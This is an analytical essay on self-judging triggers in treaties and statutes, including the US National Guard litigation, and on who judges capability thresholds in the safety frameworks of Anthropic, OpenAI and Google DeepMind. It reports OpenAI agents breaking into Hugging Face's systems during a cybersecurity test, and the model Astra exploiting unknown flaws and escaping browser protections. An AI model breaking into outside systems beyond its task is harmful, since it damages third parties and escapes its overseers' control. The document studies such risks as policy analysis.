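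A clause that lists no facts is even less suitable for a drafter who wants the facts checked, because the party using the exception can choose which facts matter. Without the reference to harvest failure, the grain clause would let a country take any measure it considers necessary to protect its essential food supply. If the government banned exports because of a drought and kept the ban for two years after the rains returned, a tribunal following the Nicaragua award would probably reject the later part of the ban. But if the government had instead cited the country's permanent dependence on imported food, the return of the rains would hardly matter. To prevent this, the drafter has to name the harvest failure in the clause and add that any measure must end when the failure does.

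## How do domestic courts read statutes that state a fact and then leave the response to an official?

AI developers operate under national law, where statutes often specify a triggering fact and leave the response to an official. A public health law might let a minister close schools during an epidemic for as long as the minister considers necessary. Someone harmed by the closure can usually find a court with power to hear the complaint, but a state harmed under a treaty often cannot. Domestic disputes are therefore mostly about how closely judges will review the minister's decision.

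### A minister who need only be "satisfied"

English courts will check some facts even when the trigger is self-judging. Under the Education Act 1944, an education minister who was "satisfied" that a local council was acting unreasonably could give it whatever directions seemed expedient. In May 1976 the Conservatives won control of the council in Tameside, near Manchester. The outgoing Labour council had arranged to end selection by ability in the area's schools that September. The new council decided to keep its selective grammar schools and had a few weeks to choose pupils for about 240 places. The Labour minister thought this unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the old plan.

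The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the minister in *Secretary of State for Education v. Tameside* (1976). Lord Wilberforce accepted that only the minister could weigh the facts. But he said that if the minister's judgment depended on certain facts, "the court must inquire whether those facts exist", and whether the minister had taken them into account. The judges also held that a council acted "unreasonably" only if no sensible council would have acted as it did, and they found no adequate basis for concluding that Tameside had acted unreasonably.

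The council did not have to show that the minister was dishonest, so *Tameside* is stricter than the good-faith review that the International Court of Justice applied to France. But judges still cannot reopen every factual dispute. In *E v. Home Secretary* (2004), the Court of Appeal said that a mistake of fact normally counts only if the true fact is uncontentious and objectively verifiable. A council could rely on an enrolment figure that the minister had misread, but probably not on a rival forecast of next year's enrolment.

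### Facts an English court finds for itself

Sometimes an English court goes further and decides the fact itself. Lawyers call such a fact a precedent fact, because it must exist before the official has the power or duty. The Children Act 1989 requires a council to house any "child in need" in its area who "appears to them" to require accommodation for certain reasons. In 2009 the UK Supreme Court heard the cases of two young asylum seekers whom Croydon and Lambeth councils had assessed as adults. The councils argued that a court could ask only whether their assessments were reasonable.

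The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the court must decide whether a person is under 18, because that question has a right or wrong answer even when the evidence is poor. It left the council to decide whether a child is "in need", because that calls for value judgments, even though the words "appears to them" do not apply to that question. Who decides therefore depends on the kind of fact as well as the wording. "Under 18" resembles GATT's "in time of war", while "in need" is more like the "heightened tension" that the Ukraine panel had to assess.

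English judges have been less firm in emergencies. A wartime regulation let the Home Secretary detain people if he had "reasonable cause to believe" that they had hostile associations. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), most of the Law Lords held that it was enough for the Home Secretary to think he had reasonable cause, which in effect added self-judging words to a trigger that lacked them. Lord Atkin objected that having reasonable cause is different from thinking one has it, just as having a broken ankle is different from thinking one has a broken ankle. Later judges accepted that he was right.

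### The National Guard statute

The best recent test of a divided clause comes from the United States. Section 12406 of title 10 of the US Code lets the President call the National Guard, a reserve force that state governors normally command, into federal service in three situations. The section resembles the grain clause with "it considers" placed before "necessary". Congress has worded related laws differently, as the table shows.

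| Statute | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Militia Act of 1795, section 1 | "whenever the United States shall be invaded", or is in imminent danger of invasion | As many militia "as he may judge necessary" |
| Section 12406 | Whenever there is an invasion or rebellion, or the danger of one, or the President "is unable with the regular forces to execute the laws" | Guard members "in such numbers as he considers necessary" |
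| Section 252, part of the Insurrection Act | "Whenever the President considers" that obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts | Militia and armed forces "as he considers necessary" |

In section 252, Congress attached self-judging words to both the trigger and the response. The triggers in section 12406 lack such words, which is good evidence that the President is not the sole judge of whether those triggers are met.

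On 7 June 2025, the day after protests against immigration raids began in Los Angeles, President Trump used section 12406 to call up at least 2,000 Guard members for 60 days. The defense secretary called up another 2,000 two days later. California and its governor, Gavin Newsom, sued. The government's lawyers argued that the words "he considers necessary" left the whole decision to the President. They told Judge Charles Breyer that courts could not review the President's decision even if he had no evidence for it.

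In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Application for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Breyer relied on the statute's wording. He wrote that the President may act "whenever" one of the situations exists, not whenever the President determines that it exists, and that the President has discretion over numbers only once it does. Breyer compared the statute to a law on filling an office whose holder has died or resigned. The President has some choice about the replacement, but a declaration that the office is vacant is still subject to review.

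Breyer nevertheless accepted the government's account of what the protesters had done. He asked only whether those events amounted to a rebellion or left the President unable to enforce the law. He defined "rebellion" using dictionaries from around 1903, when Congress passed the original version of the statute. The leading definitions described open, organised resistance to the government's authority, generally by force of arms. He had seen no evidence that protesters carried firearms or that the violence was organised. He found that neither trigger existed and ordered Trump to return the Guard to Newsom's control.

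### Why the appeals court deferred

The order never took effect. In *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it on 19 June while the appeal continued. They agreed with Breyer that courts could review the triggers, because Congress had listed three conditions and had not made the President the sole judge of them. They contrasted this statute with a law on closing military bases, which set no conditions on the President's choice to approve or reject a list of closures. They said that if they had considered only the text, they might have reviewed the triggers as courts review other facts on which an official's power depends.

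But the judges also had to deal with *Martin v. Mott*, an 1827 Supreme Court decision. Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, had refused to serve in the War of 1812, and the state seized his property to pay the resulting fine. The Supreme Court held that the authority to decide whether the emergency had arisen "belongs exclusively to the President". It therefore ruled out review of the trigger in the 1795 act, even though that act had the same division of wording that Breyer relied on, with no self-judging words in the trigger.

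California replied that *Martin* concerned a foreign invasion and soldiers who disobeyed orders. The Ninth Circuit judges answered that Congress had since re-enacted similar wording, and that the Supreme Court had in 1849 applied *Martin* to domestic unrest. Breyer had also noted that the 1827 Court feared a trial might expose secret intelligence. That concern matters little when the threat is a street protest that state and city police can see for themselves. The appeals judges still considered themselves bound by *Martin*, because only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions.

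The judges settled on a test between Breyer's approach and the government's. The President's determination must reflect a "colorable assessment of the facts and law within a 'range of honest judgment'", where "colorable" means having at least a plausible basis. They held that the President need not be completely unable to enforce the law, but that minimal interference would not be enough. Protesters had thrown concrete at federal officers and used large dumpsters as a battering ram against a garage gate. The judges concluded that Trump had probably acted lawfully under the third trigger, and did not consider whether there was a rebellion.

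The Ninth Circuit's test is close to good-faith review, but the judges had to stretch precedent to reach it. *Martin* on its face leaves nothing to review. The phrase "range of honest judgment" comes from *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), where the Supreme Court applied it to "the measures to be taken" against disorder. Those measures are the response, which section 12406 already leaves largely to the President. The Ninth Circuit applied the same leniency to the triggers, although the statute has no wording that leaves those to him. Still, its test is better than the government's position, which would have protected an absurd or dishonest decision.

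The test's results were also hard to predict. On 20 October 2025 another panel of the Ninth Circuit (2025) applied it and sided with the President over a similar call-up in Portland, Oregon. Eight days later the court set that ruling aside and agreed to rehear the case (Wilson and VanderHart, 2025, *Federal appeals court will rehear case over National Guard deployment to Portland*).

### When does the trigger stop?

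By autumn the government had extended the Los Angeles call-up, and its lawyers argued that once a first call-up was lawful, no court could ever review an extension. Breyer rejected this argument on 10 December in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Renewed Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Mueller, She Wrote's *Judge Dismantles Trump's Legal Argument for Deploying the National Guard*, which quotes the order at length, reports that he read "unable" to mean something much closer to complete incapacity than a minor two-day disruption in one place. He found no colorable basis for saying that civilian officers would have had any difficulty enforcing the law in August or October.

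The statute's present tense helped him, because it requires that the President "is unable", and trouble in June could not satisfy that condition in October. The tribunal in the Nicaragua case had to infer an end date from the government's statements about the unrest, whereas the text of Section 12406 supplies one, provided a court is willing to re-examine each extension.

### *Trump v. Illinois*

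In October 2025 Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois National Guard to protect federal staff and property in and around Chicago, relying on the third trigger. Lower courts blocked the deployment, and the government asked the Supreme Court to allow it. On 23 December, in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the majority refused without deciding how much deference the President was owed.

The majority's decision depended on the meaning of "regular forces". The government said the term meant civilian officers, such as immigration agents. The majority thought it probably meant the military, so the President would have to be unable to enforce the law even with soldiers. It reasoned that this condition probably applies only where soldiers may lawfully enforce the law. The Posse Comitatus Act forbids them to do so unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it, and the government had not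 identified any such authorization.

The majority expressly left open whether courts may review a President's findings under section 12406, and it did not discuss the words "he considers necessary". The decision therefore neither confirms nor rejects Breyer's reading of the contrast. But the majority could rule against the President without doubting anything the government had said about the violence in Chicago, which shows that judges who defer heavily on facts can still interpret the trigger themselves.

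The separate opinions suggest that review of the facts would have been light. Justice Kavanaugh agreed about "regular forces" but wrote that the President would have "great discretion" to determine whether the military was unable to enforce the law. Justice Alito, in a dissent that Justice Thomas joined, read *Martin* as suggesting that courts must accept the President's determination. Justice Gorsuch also dissented and left the question for another case.

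Alito also raised the practical difficulty that a court checking whether the military was unable to enforce the law might have to survey all the country's military needs, which he thought only the President and those under his command could do. The majority's interpretation makes the trigger much narrower, but Alito has a point that it also makes the underlying fact harder for an outsider to establish. A drafter who defines a trigger more precisely should make sure that a reviewer can examine what the new definition refers to.

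### The ruling of October 2026

The Guard deployments ended after the Supreme Court's decision. The government also gave up its Oregon appeal, which left a permanent ban on the Portland deployment in place (Wilson, 2026, *Trump administration asks court to drop its appeal over Oregon National Guard*). It tried to drop the California appeal too, but the Ninth Circuit insisted on ruling (Moore, 2026, *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat*).

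On 23 October 2026 a divided panel upheld an injunction against the Los Angeles deployment. *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), from the California governor's office, quotes the court as finding that the claim of a rebellion was not "a colorable assessment". Somin's *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* (2026) reports that the judges defined rebellion narrowly and stressed that the President was owed only limited deference. The ruling had little immediate effect because the troops had already left.

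Trump had thus passed the "honest judgment" test in June 2025 and failed it 16 months later, over the same protests. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they addressed different questions. The first came before the Supreme Court had interpreted "regular forces" and concerned the President's ability to enforce the law, while the second rejected a claim of rebellion. Whether a President is "unable" to enforce the law is a matter of degree, so a lenient court can accept a wide range of answers. A narrow definition of rebellion leaves much less room, even if the court believes everything the government says about the protests.

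### What a drafter can and cannot secure

Leaving self-judging words off a trigger makes review more likely but does not determine how strict it will be. The education minister in *Tameside* lost even though his statute had self-judging words, while the President won the first appeal in the American case without any on the triggers. The American court was lenient mainly because of a precedent about military emergencies, so an official closing schools or restricting grain exports could not count on the same treatment.

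A legislature that wants strict review can write that standard into the statute. Suppose a national grain law lets a minister restrict exports during a harvest failure by as much as the minister considers necessary. A court that followed the Ninth Circuit's first ruling would uphold the restrictions if reports of crop damage gave the minister a plausible basis for acting, even if the judges thought the harvest adequate. If the law also required the court to decide for itself, on the evidence, whether the harvest had failed, the minister would still choose how far to cut exports.

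## Who judges the thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks?

An AI developer drafts its safety framework alone and is the only party it binds, whereas legislatures write statutes for officials to follow and governments negotiate treaties with each other. Most frameworks describe a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once a model has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, reports that developers also commonly promise to halt development if the ability appears before the safeguards are ready. The model's ability is the trigger, and the safeguards or the halt are the response.

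### A trigger that creates a duty

Under the grain clause, a failed harvest releases a country from its promise not to restrict exports. Crossing a capability threshold, by contrast, usually requires a developer to add safeguards or stop. If the framework also lets the developer judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, the developer doesn't have to do either until it concludes that the model has.

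This makes self-judging wording harder to police in a framework than in a treaty. A government has to invoke an exception to use it, and others can then dispute the claim. Russia had to point to an emergency, however reluctantly, and Nicaragua lost part of its defence because of what it had told the tribunal about the unrest. But a developer can avoid a duty by saying nothing, and good-faith review achieves little if the developer never made a judgment.

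The Hong Kong panel expected the United States to show that there was an emergency, because the United States was relying on one. With AI frameworks, the burden of proof also shifts to outsiders, who would have to show that a model has crossed a threshold even though the developer holds most of the evidence. A framework can instead require the developer to show that its model is still below the threshold. Anthropic adopted such a rule in October 2024, requiring "an affirmative case" that its models were far enough from its thresholds.

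English judges have already ruled on a trigger that creates a duty, in a case about whether Croydon and Lambeth councils had to house young asylum seekers. If the councils had been left to judge the asylum seekers' ages, they could have escaped that duty by getting a plain fact wrong.

Frameworks also contain clauses that, like treaty exceptions, loosen the developer's commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow themselves to do less in certain circumstances because of what their rivals are doing.

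### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and automated research. It states the weapons thresholds as facts about a model. The lower one applies to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. "Significantly" is vague, but nothing in that threshold makes Anthropic the sole judge of whether a model meets it.

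Anthropic reserves for itself the judgment of whether the automated-research threshold is met. It will consider the threshold met "if we determine" that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons probably connected with automated AI research. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

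This is like defining a harvest failure as a 30% shortfall and then letting the exporting government measure the harvest. An outsider might be able to check some of Anthropic's criteria, but the policy does not assign anyone outside the company to do so. Anthropic can also change the criteria. The July version clarified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this hard to define.

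Crossing a threshold has had fewer direct consequences since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. The current policy separates Anthropic's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot promise to follow alone. One of the firmest duties that still depends on the automated-research threshold is outside review of the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes the dangers of its models every three to six months.

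Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable "if we conclude" that it crosses the automated-research threshold, so Anthropic makes that finding without the outside reviewers.

The redaction test sounds more independent because it refers to an outside researcher's standard, but no outside researcher applies it. The test asks whether the public version leaves out information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important", so that readers could not properly assess whether they agree with Anthropic. A court would normally apply a test of reasonableness itself. Under the policy, the test is met if Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the board, decides that it is. The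 wording suggests that any one of them is enough, which makes the duty harder to avoid than if the chief executive alone decided. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report and can object.

Other provisions reduce the risk that Anthropic will make no finding. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review, whether or not a model has crossed any threshold. Each Risk Report must also discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, which gives critics a regular statement to examine even if Anthropic believes it has crossed none. By contrast, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis of a riskier internal model within 30 days "of determining" that it has one, so it can delay the deadline by putting off the determination.

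Appendix A adds commitments that depend on competitors. The strongest applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

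The duty is much harder to start than to end, because starting it takes clear evidence that Anthropic is ahead, while a change in Anthropic's belief is enough to end it. The tribunal in *Riverside Coffee*, by contrast, tied the end of Nicaragua's protection to the end of the unrest. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the appendix's scenarios applies.

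A second commitment covers the case where every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if it cannot. If one careless rival had a model as good as Anthropic's, neither commitment to delay would apply. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in situations the appendix does not cover, but it does not commit to one.

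| Element | Anthropic's wording | Stated fact or developer's judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower weapons threshold | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic training | Stated fact, though a vague one |
| Automated-research threshold | "if we determine" | Judgment, using detailed criteria |
| Highly capable model | "if we conclude" | Judgment |
| Significant redaction | What a "reasonable external safety researcher" would think important | Outside standard, company judgment |
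| Start of the duty to delay when ahead | "clear evidence" about competitors | Demanding standard, which Anthropic applies |
| End of that duty | "no longer believe" | Judgment |

Anthropic also interprets its own policy, which the table does not show. Its Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

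### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, which calls for safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which calls for safeguards during development too. The thresholds contain no self-judging words. For example, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction.

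Under a later section of the framework, OpenAI itself decides whether these thresholds are met, unlike "in time of war" in GATT, which a panel can check. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, reviews test results and exercises "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Its recommendations go to the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, who makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board itself can reverse it. OpenAI may bring in outside testers if it decides that a model warrants them. A drafter who wants a reviewable trigger therefore has to read the whole document, because a self-judging rule about procedure can make a threshold stated as a fact unreviewable.

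The framework partly addresses cases where OpenAI has made no formal finding. If a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, OpenAI will begin work on safeguards before it makes that finding. This lowers the evidence needed to trigger the work, but OpenAI still judges whether a crossing appears likely.

Section 4.3 works in the opposite direction and resembles a treaty exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first "rigorously confirm" the release and then meet four conditions, each involving a different kind of claim.

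| Element | OpenAI's wording | Stated fact or developer's judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's release | "rigorously confirm" | Fact, which OpenAI confirms |
| No meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm | "we assess" | Judgment |
| Announcement of the change | "publicly acknowledge" | Fact |
| Safeguards still stronger than the rival's | "more protective" | Fact, with no self-judging words |
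| Evidence for that claim | "share information to validate" | Fact |

Outsiders can check more under this clause than under the thresholds. OpenAI must announce that it is using the clause, and the announcement would identify an event that the rival and independent researchers could also investigate. They could dispute whether OpenAI's safeguards were really stronger, but its judgment about overall risk would be much harder to contest. The duty to announce the change serves part of the purpose that notification serves in the Japan–Peru investment treaty, although nobody outside OpenAI can reject its reliance on the clause.

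*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards do not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide. The critique also raised concerns about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity, which was disputed less than a year later.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

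In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards that its safety framework required against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). The group argued that this also broke California's new AI safety law. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

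The disagreement comes from the layout of a table in the framework, which puts risks and safeguards in separate columns. For High cyber capability, the risk column describes how a model able to get around OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's efforts to manage every other risk. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" but does not mention autonomy.

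The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. A condition in the description of a risk does not automatically limit the duty in the next column, and OpenAI could easily have repeated it there. But OpenAI's reading has some support, because the safeguards are supposed to address the risks beside them, and the risk of a model evading OpenAI's controls is the one that the table ties to autonomy. Another part of the framework, on long-range autonomy, calls for a report on misalignment safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities". That could mean every such model or only the autonomous ones.

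OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, so the two sides could disagree about what the trigger was without needing to dispute the model's capabilities. In *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court could consider what "regular forces" meant, but the framework names no outside body to interpret "in conjunction with". OpenAI, which drafted the ambiguous wording, was therefore also the first to say what it meant. A developer can escape a duty by interpreting its own wording this way, without making any doubtful finding of fact.

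### The Astra determination

OpenAI's next important finding went against its interest in moving quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical.

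On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) worded the finding slightly differently, stating that the company had "determined that Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability". OpenAI now applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra and monitored all use of the model with tools. It had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, partly because OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

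OpenAI took the final step on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. While taking the second test, Astra discovered and used two unknown flaws. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser's protections and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

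This episode is good evidence against the fear that a developer will never find that its model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI acted on preliminary results, and its final reading of the threshold was, if anything, cautious. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while OpenAI's published examples concern browser software and one operating system, so a sceptical reviewer might have asked for more evidence before calling the model Critical. The incentives are mixed, however, because a developer that announces a model is dangerously capable also advertises its quality to customers.

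It is less clear that OpenAI did everything required by its finding that Astra was Critical. For a Critical model, the framework's table requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An appendix to the 2025 text described High standards but no Critical ones, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the framework as a commitment to pause development once a model reached the threshold. OpenAI paused parts of Astra's training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical, it restarted a large training run for future versions of the model.

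In its defense, OpenAI could say that in August it had found only that Astra "may" be Critical, while the halt rule applies to models that are. It may also have regarded its new security requirements as the missing Critical standard. Both arguments are plausible, but the framework lets OpenAI decide whether the halt has begun and end it by specifying safeguards. In the September announcement, the company both designated Astra as Critical and said it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release. A divided clause would still leave the judgment about safeguards to the developer, because it concerns the response. But the timing of the halt depends on the trigger, on which an outsider could have had a useful opinion.

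Anthropic had made a comparable judgment about itself in mid-August, when it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, which describe what a model could do if the company took no precautions. The company also sets alert thresholds on its tests to warn it before a model reaches one of these levels. An alert is fairly close to a stated fact, because it depends on a test result. But Google DeepMind chooses the test and the alert threshold, and itself assesses whether the model has reached the level. The framework says the company aims to inform governments if "we assess" that such a model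 poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. If the company does not make that assessment, the clause gives a government no basis for requesting information.

### From thresholds to safety cases

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It had published a separate document in May on complying with Californian and European law, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. No replacement appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page.

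OpenAI has meanwhile turned to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said a framework to codify the practice was still in preparation.

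A rule of this kind largely avoids the problem of the missing finding. If every frontier run needs a safety case, the developer cannot escape the duty by failing to notice that a model has become dangerous. Somebody still has to judge whether the safety case is good enough.

Outsiders have begun to gain access to the evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company to evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. This is an advance on a framework that offered outside testing only when OpenAI thought a model warranted it, but evaluating safeguards does not include deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

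OpenAI has also proposed that several developers share thresholds and prove at each one that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, reports that the proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or how to pass it.

### Why developers keep the judgment

Developers have several reasons for keeping these decisions, the most persuasive being the limits of testing. Anthropic dropped its fixed list of evaluations in 2024 because tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It had also found that one of its original triggers, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, was first set at a level that did not justify the attached safeguards. OpenAI treats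 any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. These are fair objections to a rigid trigger, like the harvest threshold that a country misses by two percentage points. But an outsider can also weigh all the evidence and allow for a poor test, so the objections do not show that the developer must be the only judge.

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force, but Anthropic (2026) added that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It therefore carried out the duty that crossing the threshold would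 have triggered without first settling whether the model had crossed it.

Another reason is the shortage of suitable reviewers. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing its Risk Reports, and calls its outside reviews an experiment. It wants reviewers who have relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic and a reputation that does not depend on pleasing AI companies. Few organisations can meet all these conditions. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, although under its policy Anthropic would already give reviewers nearly everything it can legally share.

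Anthropic cites competition as its reason for making fewer promises about safeguards. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its influence. This is a serious argument about whether a developer should have to stop alone, but a much weaker one about the trigger, because a rival's progress does not change what Anthropic's own model can do. An outside reviewer could also find that the model has crossed a threshold without dictating what Anthropic does next.

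Anthropic's policy says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and determine whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic therefore does not defend self-judgment as a permanent arrangement. Third-party governance would give outsiders more authority than a divided clause does, because they would judge the safeguards as well as the threshold.

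## Which threshold facts could an outsider establish?

An outside assessor's ability to decide whether a threshold has been met depends on who holds the evidence and how much competent people could still disagree after seeing all of it. The table lists the seven main kinds of trigger that safety frameworks and AI laws rely on, roughly from the easiest to establish to the hardest.

| Trigger | Evidence and access needed | How far competent assessors could disagree |
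|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip numbers, running time and training logs | Little, unless the figure is close to the legal line |
| A rival's public release | The released model | Hardly at all on the release, more on the safeguards |
| A reported incident | Logs from the developer and from anyone harmed | Little on what happened, more on how serious it was |
| A score on a named test | The model without its safeguards, and permission to train it | Little on the score, a lot on the ability behind it |
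| Real-world help to an attacker | Trials with human volunteers, lasting weeks or months | From no help to substantial help |
| Acceleration of AI research | Internal research records | Widely, even on whether there is any acceleration |
| A lead over competitors | Unreleased models at several companies | Widely, unless one assessor can see them all |

### Training compute

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For an ordinary language model, a good estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

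Many developers keep these figures secret, but an assessor with access to company records can instead calculate the total number of operations from the hardware. Twenty thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second for 100 days perform about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bills provide an independent check.

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently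 substantiated, it rejects the argument and the duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, test results and number of users. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons.

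This procedure suits a fact that is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A heavily trained model may be harmless, and a small model may be dangerous if it learned from a larger one's outputs. The presumption and the power to designate allow for both cases and put the burden of argument on the developer. A developer gains little by making no finding, because the Commission can designate a model it learns about in some other way.

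The Commission can also demand documents, appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but the courts generally overturn complex technical assessments only for manifest error.

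California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). Llama 3.1 405B would be above the EU threshold and below California's. The two laws also differ in which compute they count. California includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The EU also includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, which California's definition does not mention.

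Assessors will therefore argue more about what to count than about the arithmetic. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, and an error of that size matters only when the estimate is near the threshold.

### Releases and incidents

A rival's public release is even easier to confirm, but OpenAI's clause on competitors also depends on how capable the rival's system is and how well its developer protects it. An assessor can use the system to test its capability and try to get past its safeguards. Some protections, such as monitoring accounts for suspicious behaviour, are hard to judge from outside. If the rival has published the model's weights, there is less to dispute, because anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards.

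Incidents usually leave evidence in more than one place. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies had systems to examine. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that OpenAI also disclosed the break-in publicly and to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. LawAI contrasts this with recent assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

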